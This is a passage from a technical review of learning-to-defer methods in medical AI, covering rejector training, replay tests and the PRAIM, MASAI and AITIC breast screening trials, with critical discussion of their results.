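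Many hospitals have to use a classifier as it is. A hospital that buys one typically gets its scores but not the means to retrain it, and retraining would turn it into a different product from the one the manufacturer tested and the regulator approved. The hospital can still run the software on its own past cases, compare the results with its radiologists' verdicts, and train a rejector. CoDoC works this way.

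Fixing the classifier also makes the learning problem much simpler. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that a record has no bearing on the choice if the model and the expert are both right or both wrong, since the outcome is the same either way. If the expert's time is free, the only records that matter are those where exactly one of them is right, and the rejector has to predict which one. This is ordinary yes-or-no classification, for which good tools exist.

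The rejector learns only from cases where exactly one of the model and the expert is right, so most records are of no use to it. In the earlier example, if the two err independently within each of the three types of case, about 149 of every 1,000 cases are useful. Type B, the only type worth deferring, supplies 52 of these, with the expert right on 36 and the model right on 16. In German screening, about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, so at most about 6 useful records per 1,000 women screened can involve a cancer. Unless developers add cancer cases or give them more weight, the rejector learns mostly about false alarms.

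A recent two-stage method by Soen and colleagues starts from two hypothetical reweightings of the patient population, one giving more weight to cases the model gets right and the other to cases the expert gets right. The ratio of a case's two weights is its deferral score, and a programme can raise or lower the score threshold for deferring.

Joint training also has a practical drawback, even where it is possible. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that a jointly trained classifier can perform worst on the cases it was meant to defer. If the experts are unavailable and the model has to decide those cases itself, it does more damage than a classifier trained on all cases would.

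### When few cases have an expert's answer

Most collections of medical images include the true answer for each image but not the answer of the particular expert who will receive the deferred cases. Joint training can use only the images that have both, whereas two-stage training can fit the classifier on the whole collection and train the rejector on the smaller set with expert answers. Charusaie and colleagues prove that two-stage training can give a better guarantee when few images have expert answers, provided that the model can represent the best possible classifier.

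A hospital can also choose which answers to collect. Before deferring cases to a new radiologist, it needs to know her strengths and weaknesses, but asking her to read thousands of old exams is impractical. Charusaie and colleagues designed an *active learning* method that selects the past cases whose readings would reveal most about where she errs, then trains the classifier and rejector on the resulting data.

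Alves and colleagues address a different kind of scarcity in fraud detection, where a team of analysts shares the alerts and usually only one analyst has decided each alert. Earlier methods for several experts needed every expert's answer on every case. Their method, DeCCaF, trains one model of the whole team, which takes the case and the analyst's identity and estimates the chance that this analyst would be right. What the model learns from other analysts helps it make this estimate for an analyst with few past decisions. Screening archives have a similar gap, since each exam has verdicts from only two readers out of a larger pool.

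Because real expert data is scarce, most researchers test their systems on simulated experts, which they create by adding errors to correct answers. Often the simulated expert is perfect on some categories and guesses on the rest. Alves and colleagues criticise such experts as too simple. Their own nine analysts were also simulated, but made errors that depended on the details of each case.

### Choosing among several experts

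With several experts, the rejector also has to choose which expert gets the case. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the softmax and yes-or-no losses by giving each expert a separate "defer" output. For each record, the loss includes a term for every expert who was right.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding good experts can make a trained system worse, even though it should never make the best possible system worse. They used ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was right 85% of the time on its own five breeds, 75% on other dogs, and no better than chance on everything else. As they added experts, the test accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell.

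The cause is the denominator. With one expert, every output is divided by 1 + q. With several, it is divided by 1 plus the sum of all their chances of being right. The earlier example, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two answers, shows the effect if every expert is right 90% of the time:

| Experts | "Cancer" output | "No cancer" output | Each "defer" output | Gap between the two answers |
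|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The outputs stay in the correct order, but the gap the classifier learns from keeps shrinking. This looks like the underfitting that Narasimhan and colleagues found, but it happens even when the experts' time is free, and earlier fixes don't solve it.

Liu and colleagues fix this problem by letting only one expert per record add a term to the loss. They take the experts who were right on the case and pick the one with the highest "defer" output at that point in training. The total weight on a record then never exceeds 2, however large the team. If experts who were wrong could also be picked, the loss would jump whenever the top position passed from an expert who was right to one who was wrong, and small training steps can't cope with jumps. Liu and colleagues prove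 that the new loss is consistent, and it improved results with both simulated and real experts. Many of the older methods still have a different weakness. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that losses extending the earlier ones to several experts can miss an errorless solution even when there is only one expert.

A system may also choose what an expert sees. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to pick an expert together with a source of information, such as a retrieved document or an extra test, before it knows what that source contains. A source can correct one expert's mistake and be useless to another, so the best expert without it may not be the best with it. Buying every source for every training record would be expensive, so their method uses one expert without advice as a reference,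 since her result is available on every record. It then learns how often each other option is wrong when she is right and when she is wrong. If an option is wrong 10% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, and she is wrong on 20% of cases, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

### Limited hours and queues

If one radiologist is better than the model and all her colleagues on every kind of exam, the basic rule sends every case to her, so real systems need a limit on deferrals. Developers can set a maximum share of deferred cases during training, but that limit stays fixed while staff numbers change from day to day.

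DeCCaF applies the limits on experts' workloads when the system runs. It takes a batch of cases, the estimated chances of error and the number of cases each expert can handle that day, and computes the assignment with the lowest total expected cost. This can mean giving the best expert cases she is less likely to get right. Suppose that she is right on 95% of ordinary exams and 90% of difficult ones, that her colleague is right on 94% and 70%, and that each has time for one exam. She should take the difficult exam, because her advantage over her colleague is 20 points on difficult exams and only 1 point on ordinary ones. In Alves and colleagues' fraud tests, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

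A daily limit still does not account for waiting time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models the deferred cases as a queue, with a penalty for every round a case waits. The system should defer a case only if the expected penalty for a model error exceeds the penalty for a review plus that for the delay it causes. Suppose an expert finishes a case in half of all rounds and no more cases arrive. A case that joins an empty queue waits two rounds on average, and one that joins behind nine others waits twenty. If each round of waiting counts as 0.01 errors and the review itself has no penalty, the delay counts as 0.02 errors in the first situation and 0.20 in the second. A case on which the model is 85% likely to be right carries 0.15 expected errors, so it should go to the expert when the queue is empty but not when nine cases are waiting.

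Saketos and colleagues let the system learn the model's accuracy while it operates, and they assume the expert is always right. Unlike a system that learns from records collected in advance, theirs finds out whether the model was correct only on deferred cases, and only after the expert has reached them.

Simple averages can then go badly wrong. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time at a certain level of confidence. There is a one-in-three chance that the model was right on all of the first five cases the expert reviews at that level. If so, the estimated accuracy is 100%, and the system stops deferring such cases and gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm instead uses a cautious lower bound on accuracy. With 50,000 cases planned, five correct answers out of five give a lower bound of only 7%, so the system keeps deferring. A hundred out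 of a hundred give 88%. In tests with a language model on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account lowered the total cost whenever the expert could not keep up with the deferrals.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) also covers learning during operation but assumes more feedback. Although the system sees an answer only from the expert it consults, it learns the true outcome every time, as a weather forecaster does the next day. It can therefore keep measuring its own model's errors even when it consults nobody. It can also learn to correct an expert who makes a consistent error, such as always forecasting temperatures too high.

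A screening programme is closer to the situation Saketos and colleagues describe, because a woman whose exam the system files as normal has no biopsy, and a missed cancer may not be found until years later. Their cautious bound protects against closing cases too early, but it relies on the model's accuracy at each level of confidence staying the same. Once the bound is high enough, the system accepts those cases without further review. If the model later becomes less accurate at that level, for example after a clinic changes its X-ray machines, there are no new reviews to reveal the change.

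## Tests on recorded clinical readings

Researchers usually test a deferral system on a hospital's archive before anyone uses it on patients. In such a *replay*, they run the classifier and the rejector on past cases that have a known outcome and a recorded human reading. If the system defers a case, they use the recorded reading as its answer; otherwise, they use the classifier's answer. Then they count the system's errors and compare them with the errors in the human readings alone.

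A replay puts no patient at risk, and researchers can try dozens of thresholds on the same archive. But it tests less than it seems to. On a deferred case, the system and the human have the same answer by construction, so they are right or wrong together. Any difference between them comes from the AI-closed cases:

change in errors = classifier's errors on closed cases − human errors on the same cases

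So a replay measures whether the classifier does better than the expert on the cases it decides itself, but not how well experts handle deferred cases in a working deferral system.

### Two thresholds on German mammograms

Leibig and colleagues had an archive of 1,193,197 German screening exams. At the two outside sites, they tested their thresholds on 2,793 exams with cancer and 80,058 without. Two radiologists had read each exam independently, and the test averages over both readers. The comparison is therefore with one radiologist before the consensus conference, not with the whole programme.

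In the table, the first percentage for each deferral setting is the share of cancers that scored above the lower threshold. The second is the share of normal exams that scored below the upper threshold. Both percentages come from the separate data that Leibig and colleagues used to set the thresholds.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly filed as normal with no reading |
|---|---|---|---|
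| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 0% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, 97% and 98% (main setting) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, 99% and 99% | 89.6% | 94.0% | 44.5% |
| Deferral, 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the radiologist. Yet at the main setting, deferral raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 (0.9 if calculated from the table's rounded figures) compared with the radiologist alone. This is possible because the classifier made most of its mistakes on exams with middling scores, which it passed to radiologists. It was more accurate than the radiologists on the exams it decided itself.

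Filing exams below the lower threshold as normal can remove the radiologist's false alarms, but it can never find a cancer she missed. Marking exams above the upper threshold as suspicious can find missed cancers, but it can also add false alarms. The main setting improves both measures because the upper threshold adds more detected cancers than the lower one loses, and the lower one removes more false alarms than the upper one adds. With a looser upper threshold, as in the last row, the system finds more cancers but raises more false alarms than the radiologist does.

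At the German rate of about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, for every 6,400 women screened, the main setting would find roughly one more cancer than a single radiologist would. It would also send about 64 fewer healthy women's exams to the consensus conference.

However, the German programme already has a second radiologist. Since the data include only cancers found by screening, double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition, which no deferral system could beat in this test. One radiologist had missed the additional cancers that the software found, but the other had caught them. The replay therefore shows that software can do part of the second reader's job, but it can't show that a programme with two readers would find more cancers with the software's help.

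Leibig and colleagues also suggest having both radiologists use the software, which they calculate would save more work than replacing one reader entirely. If both used the same thresholds, though, the software would close the same exams for both, and no radiologist would read roughly 63% of all exams. The lack of interval cancers matters most here because it leaves some confident errors uncounted. Leibig and colleagues say that research on this version should include interval cancers.

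The replay also differs from the proposed product. In use, a radiologist would receive a pre-filled normal report for each low-scoring exam and a warning if she marked a high-scoring exam as unsuspicious. The replay assumes that she accepts every report and every warning. Results would be better than in the replay if she corrected some of the software's errors, but part of the gain would be lost if she dismissed correct warnings. Eisemann and colleagues later studied radiologists who used such reports and warnings at working German sites. Vara funded the replay and took part in collecting and analysing the data.

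### Learning from a small number of cancers

Leibig and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that worked best on past exams. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that this search becomes unreliable when the past exams include few cancers, because many pairs of thresholds do equally well. They designed CoDoC's rejector to deal with this problem.

Each of CoDoC's training records contains the classifier's score z, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome. The classifier reports disease when z is above a fixed cut-off. For each value of z, CoDoC estimates how much the system would gain by deferring, which Dvijotham and colleagues call the *advantage*. Let λ be the weight on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity.

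Below the cut-off, the classifier says "no disease". Deferring helps the patients with disease whom the clinician flags and harms the healthy patients whom she flags. The advantage is then

λ · P(z, flagged | disease) − (1 − λ) · P(z, flagged | no disease)

where P(z, flagged | disease) is the share of all patients with disease who have the score z and whom the clinician flagged. Above the cut-off, the classifier says "disease", so deferring helps the healthy patients whom she clears and harms the patients with disease whom she clears:

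(1 − λ) · P(z, cleared | no disease) − λ · P(z, cleared | disease)

CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. If, in a band of scores just below the cut-off, the reader flagged 3% of all women with cancer and 1% of all healthy women, then with λ = 0.5 the advantage is 0.5 × 3% − 0.5 × 1% = 1%, and the system defers these exams. If, in the lowest band, she flagged only 0.1% of all women with cancer and 2% of all healthy women, the advantage is −0.95%, and the system files those exams as normal.

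When there are few cancers, the raw shares jump up and down from one score to the next. CoDoC smooths them by *kernel density estimation*, which replaces each past case with a small hill centred on its score and adds up the hills. It uses a separate set of cases to choose the width of the hills. The thresholds are the points where the smoothed advantage crosses zero. This method gave nearly the same results as a plain threshold search on large data sets, and better results when it had fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from.

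### CoDoC on breast cancer

The main British test used exams from 25,856 women at two English centres. Dvijotham and colleagues counted all 414 cancers that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months. This avoids the main weakness of the German replay, in which double reading had a perfect score by definition.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
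| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

In the main result, CoDoC deferred to double reading and had 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. Human readings per exam fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The second-to-last row of the table supports the direction of the accuracy claim, since both measures are slightly higher than for double reading.

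Some of the other claims depend on a generous definition of "non-inferior". Dvijotham and colleagues set the margin at 5 percentage points. They describe the last row as a gain in sensitivity at non-inferior specificity, although specificity is one point lower, which means about 10 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. A 5-point loss would add 50 false alarms per 1,000 to the 39 that double reading produces.

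According to the 2022 preprint, CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of that reader's time. At that setting, its sensitivity was 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading. It detected about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers but raised slightly fewer false alarms.

CoDoC's largest gain came on the New York data, where it worked with a different developer's classifier. It kept the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and cut readings by 53%. But the training and test halves of the data together contained only 61 exams with a malignant tumour, so the sensitivity figure is based on about 30 cancers, each worth more than 3 percentage points. The reference standard was a biopsy within 120 days. Because a biopsy usually follows a radiologist's suspicion, most cancers that the radiologist missed would count as healthy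 exams.

One result is relevant to hospitals that buy a classifier they can't retrain. At a community screening centre in the United States, a classifier trained elsewhere became clearly less accurate. Dvijotham and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained the rejector on local cases. Combining the classifier with the local radiologists was then more accurate than using either alone, with 55% fewer readings. Training the rejector on just 40 local cases brought some improvement.

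CoDoC also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader whose opinions were not in its training data. This suggests that the rejector had learned more about where the classifier is weak than about the habits of particular readers. Google or one of its subsidiaries paid for the study, and most of its authors were Google employees with stock in the company.

### When confidence scores leave nothing to gain

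The tuberculosis replay has the cleanest reference standard of the CoDoC replays. At three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, 23,954 people had both a chest X-ray and Xpert, a genetic test for tuberculosis bacteria. Everyone took the Xpert test regardless of what the X-ray showed, so cases missed on the X-ray stayed in the data. Three radiologists and five commercial AI systems read the X-rays, and the task was to decide who should go on to have the Xpert test.

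All five AI systems were more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC still raised specificity for three of them, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone, and required one human reading for every three or four people. It did not improve on the two strongest systems.

Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better rejector could have helped those two. They allowed up to ten separate bands of scores for deferral and trained the rejector on the test cases themselves, which an ordinary test would not allow. This gives an upper limit for any rule that uses only the confidence score, and the limit was barely above the accuracy of the AI alone.

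The radiologists presumably got some cases right that these two systems got wrong, but the scores did not identify those cases. A rejector that also used the X-ray might do better, since the upper limit doesn't apply to it. For a hospital with only the scores, the test is useful before any purchase because the archive can show that deferral would not improve a particular classifier's results.

### Adding AI guidance as a third option

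CoDoC used recorded readings four years before the study by Sun and colleagues, who call theirs the first to evaluate learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. Their study adds readings that radiologists made with AI assistance. The data come from Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays. For each of 14 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, it records the AI's estimate and radiologists' estimates with and without that AI output.

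Classic deferral, which has no guidance option, only matched the AI's accuracy of 92.0%. Radiologists who always had AI guidance reached 92.3%. When the rejector could also choose to defer with guidance, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and 38.2% of decisions went to radiologists.

The best rejector was a small neural network trained with an ordinary loss for yes-or-no classification to predict who would be right. A rejector trained with a surrogate loss designed for learning to defer reached at most 94.4%. The theoretical guarantees for such losses assume unlimited data, but there were only 324 images.

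A rejector given only the name of the finding, without the image, also reached 97.5%. Such a rule divides the work the same way on every X-ray. For example, it might always leave fractures to the AI and always send another finding to the radiologist. If it defers about 38% of decisions, the radiologist decides roughly 5 of the 14 findings on each X-ray, so she still has to open every image. The gain in accuracy may be real, but splitting the findings within each case saves much less of her time than letting the AI close whole cases would.

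This also makes the failure of classic deferral hard to interpret. Since each side was better on some findings, simply assigning each finding to the better side should have beaten both. Sun and colleagues suspect *overfitting*, where the rejector learned accidental patterns in its training cases. If so, the gap between 92.0% and 97.5% partly reflects poor training of the classic version and overstates the value of guidance.

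The human expert in the comparison is also artificial. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues averaged the readings of each image and treated the result as a single expert's. Averaging cancels some individual mistakes and hides the differences between readers, whereas a hospital would send a deferred case to one person.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, where the guidance option reached 98.8% and 96.9%. Classic deferral also beat the AI and the radiologists, with 95.0% and 95.3%. But these collections contain no readings made with AI assistance. They simulated the AI and the guided radiologists by randomly flipping correct answers at a rate chosen for each finding. A real radiologist who sees a wrong AI answer may follow it, so the two would tend to make errors on the same images. Random flips leave this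 out, so the two larger tests provide little evidence about whether real guidance helps.

### Assigning cases or assisting the radiologist

The experiment that produced the Collab-CXR readings gives a reason to doubt the value of guidance. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read 324 chest X-rays from Stanford under four conditions, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. A finding counted as present if the panel's average estimate was above 50%.

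The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates toward the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate, and they took 4% longer. Seeing a prediction made them more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability close to zero, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both judgements came from the same image, so they tended to count the same evidence twice. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, the AI's response to that shadow should change her mind very little.

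Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the panel's on average. The AI had no access to the history, so this is direct evidence that side information is valuable.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how best to divide the cases. For each value of the AI's score, a case could go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10, about what they had paid. They estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm was half as bad as a missed finding, but they didn't know what a missed finding costs in dollars, so they tried a wide range of values.

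For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to 51% of them, and decide most of these without the AI's prediction. The most accurate division of cases between the AI and radiologists produces fewer errors than sending every case to an unassisted radiologist, and saves $4.90 per case.

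If radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own information correctly, the best division would send many more cases to a radiologist with AI guidance. The argument for plain deferral in this experiment therefore depends partly on how badly radiologists use the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that training radiologists might change this, but they did not test it.

This is difficult to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' result, where guidance accounted for the whole gain. Agarwal and colleagues kept individual radiologists separate, concentrated on two broad findings and gave missed findings more weight, whereas Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists, covered 14 findings and counted every error equally. The experiment with individual readers is closer to what would happen in a hospital, so the 97.5% needs to be confirmed on unpooled readings before anyone relies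 on it.

### The assumption behind every replay

All these calculations assume that the expert would have given the same answer if she had seen only the deferred cases. Archived readings can't be used to test this, because the radiologists also read the cases that the system would have closed. Agarwal and colleagues had people read cases with and without AI, which removes one assumption. But those people read randomly selected cases, not cases selected by a rejector. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a system that defers only some cases may change how difficult radiologists expect their cases to be.

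The assumption also appears in newer work. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes a system that outlines structures in medical images and defers individual regions to experts. Its tests on real clinicians' work use outlines the clinicians had already drawn in place of the corrections they would make to the deferred regions. Mou and colleagues vary their simulated radiologist's accuracy over the working week, but only by time of day and day of the week, not by the mix of cases the system sends.

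A deferral system can change that mix considerably. Suppose a gate-keeper system files 63% of screening exams as normal and keeps 97% of the cancers for the radiologist. She used to see about 6 cancers per 1,000 exams and now sees about 16. Leibig and colleagues expect cancer to be about as common among the exams their own system defers as in the whole population, since it removes the most suspicious exams as well as the most ordinary ones. Even so, the radiologist would read few of the plainly normal exams that used to fill most of her day.

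The gains in the replays are small enough that a modest change in how the radiologist reads would matter. In the German test, about 35% of the normal exams go to her. A rise of 3 percentage points in her false-alarm rate on those exams would cancel the gain in specificity. If half of the cancers are among the deferred exams, a fall of about 5 percentage points in her sensitivity on them would cancel the gain in cancers found. Her reading could also improve, for instance if she had more time for each exam, in which case the replays would understate the benefit.

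## Trials in working screening programmes

A replay uses radiologists' archived answers, so only a trial in a working programme can show what they do once the AI has changed their work. Three large breast screening trials have reported such results. In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, two radiologists still read every exam and could choose whether to use the AI's output. In the Swedish trial MASAI, the AI's score determined whether an exam got one reader or two. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how this affected detection and workload. The Spanish trial AITIC, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026), went furthest by testing a strategy that files low-risk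 exams as normal with no reader.

| | PRAIM (Germany) | MASAI (Sweden) | AITIC (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing rule | Low score: "normal" tag. High score: warning if the reader clears the exam | Score 1–9: one reader. Score 10: two readers | Score 1–7: filed as normal. Score 8–10: two readers |
| Human readers per exam | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 2 |
| Comparison group | Exams that nobody read in the AI viewer | Women allocated at random | The same women's exams, read without AI |
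| Women | 461,818 | 105,934 | 31,301 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, AI against standard | 6.7 against 5.7 (adjusted) | 6.4 against 5.0 | 7.3 against 6.3 |
| Women recalled, AI against standard | 3.7% against 3.8% (adjusted) | 2.1% against 1.9% | 5.5% against 4.8% |
| Human readings | No reduction | 44.2% fewer | 63.6% fewer |

"Standard" means double reading without AI in all three trials. Results can be compared only within a column, because the programmes differ. Before AI was involved, the Swedish programme recalled about 2% of women and the Spanish one almost 5%.

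AI can also add human readings instead of removing them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in one part of the GEMINI study, the software sent 1,345 exams, or 12.4%, for an extra human review. The readers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers. They dismissed over half of the extra reviews after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, side information that the software could not take into account.

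### PRAIM: two readers and an optional AI viewer

PRAIM put the design from Leibig and colleagues' replay into practice, except that the AI decided no case on its own. The viewer tagged low-scoring exams "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If she judged a high-scoring exam normal, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she could change her verdict or keep it. The developers used past exams to set the thresholds so that about 60% would get the tag and 1.5% would count as highly suspicious.

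The replay assumed that radiologists would accept every warning. In PRAIM, they saw a warning on 2,233 exams and accepted it on 1,077, just under half. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be true of most, but two people read each exam, and the other reader may have been suspicious without a warning. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were for real cancers, but follow-up over two to three years should help to establish this.

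After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected than the control group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 5.7% to 30.8%. The recall rate was slightly lower in the AI group, and 17.9% of the women recalled had cancer, compared with 14.9% in the control group.

PRAIM did not allocate exams at random, so the reliability of these figures depends on the adjustment. Each reader chose a viewer exam by exam, and an exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report in the AI viewer. Readers could see the "normal" tag before they chose. Some radiologists read the tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software could enlarge all four images at once, and its annotations were easier to show to colleagues in the consensus conference.

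The AI group therefore had a larger share of easy exams, with 59.4% carrying the tag compared with 53.3% in the control group. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 per 1,000 in the control group.

When Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit, they had to change their analysis plan. They estimated each exam's *propensity score*, its chance of landing in the AI group given the pair of radiologists and whether the exam was tagged. They then gave the most weight to exams with a chance near one half, which could easily have landed in either group. As a check on the direction of the correction, giving both groups the same share of tagged exams, and changing nothing else, moves the detection rates to about 6.9 and 5.6.

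The adjustment does not directly account for differences among the untagged exams. About 3.7% of these were classed as highly suspicious in the AI group, compared with 3.3% in the control group, and such exams are far more likely to show cancer. If the gap arose because some sites both used the AI more and saw more cancers, adjusting for the pair of radiologists should remove much of its effect. Otherwise, part of the extra detection comes from which exams ended up in each group. Some control-group readers had also seen the worklist, so they knew which exams the AI had not tagged as normal.

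More than half of the additional cancers were *ductal carcinoma in situ* (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm. Detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. The results do not yet include interval cancers.

PRAIM's strength is its realism. The 119 radiologists worked with machines from five manufacturers, and the company updated its software ten times during the study. The results suggest that radiologists who choose how to use such a tool do at least as well as before. But PRAIM doesn't test deferral, because the tagged exams go unread only in a hypothetical calculation in the paper.

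It also provides little evidence about reading time. Radiologists read the tagged exams faster, but ordinary-looking exams probably take less time even without a tag. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group, so they could not tell how much of the difference was due to the tag.

### MASAI: one reader or two

In the AI group of the MASAI trial, one radiologist instead of two read most exams. The trial's software, Transpara, gives each exam a score from 1 to 10, and each whole number is meant to cover about a tenth of all exams. One radiologist read the exams scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe this procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

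The radiologists saw the score of every exam in the AI group. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images alone and then looked at the software's marks on suspicious areas. A special flag marked roughly the top 1% of exams, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 189 of the 490 flagged women, of whom 136 had cancer.

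Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence how radiologists read the scans. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was likely.

The hospital's image archive assigned each exam to a group at random after the images were taken, so radiologists could not pick the easy exams for the AI as they had in PRAIM. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's exams to read.

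AI-supported screening found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group. It added almost no false alarms, with 772 women without cancer recalled in the AI group and 765 in the control group. Radiologists performed 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, or about 1.2 and 2.1 per woman. Lång and colleagues estimated that the reduction at the interim stage was equivalent to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 exams an hour, but they did not measure the time saved.

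The interim figures also show why dropping the second reader did so little harm. Exams with a score of 10 made up 7% of the total but contained 208 of the 244 detected cancers, or about 72 per 1,000 exams, compared with about 1 per 1,000 among the other exams. If one radiologist misses one cancer in eight, as in the German replay, a second reading could find about nine missed cancers in every 1,000 exams that score 10, but only about one in every 8,000 of the others.

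The main question was whether AI-supported screening would miss more cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years and counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin, here 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its margin.

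ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the AI lowers the rate of later diagnoses by 12%, based on 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it. A difference that size would often arise by chance, so it does not establish a reduction. The counts of aggressive interval cancers, 43 against 59, are smaller still and need the same caution. Gommers and colleagues present them only as a description.

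Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group than in the control group (80.5% versus 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both. But sensitivity depends on the total number of cancers found. Random allocation should give both groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

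The remaining 65 may include tumours that the next screening round would have found and tumours that would never have caused harm, as well as some chance variation. All 65 count as successes in the sensitivity figure, which would be about 77% without them.

The characteristics of the extra cancers are fairly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 were invasive, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ, and about half of that increase was high-grade, the form most likely to progress. Later screening rounds will show how much of the gain was earlier detection, which should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

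MASAI compared two complete ways of running a programme, so it can't show how much the scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1% each contributed to the AI method's results. The trial took place at one reading centre, with one make of mammography machine, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read exams alone. A programme with less experienced readers might get a different result.

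At least one radiologist read every exam, including those with the lowest scores. For that reason, Jessie Gommers, first author of the final report, told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun introducing AI-supported screening.

### AITIC: exams closed without a reader

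AITIC used the same version of Transpara, but under its AI strategy, no radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 7. In MASAI, one radiologist would have read each of these exams. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 19,917 of the 31,301 exams went unread. Two radiologists, supported by the AI, read each of the remaining 11,384. This took 22,768 readings instead of 62,602.

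Every exam also went through standard double reading, so each woman served as her own control. This paired design removes differences between groups of women, which is why a trial less than a third the size of MASAI could produce a clear result on detection. The AI strategy found 228 cancers and standard reading found 198, an increase of 15.2% (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%).

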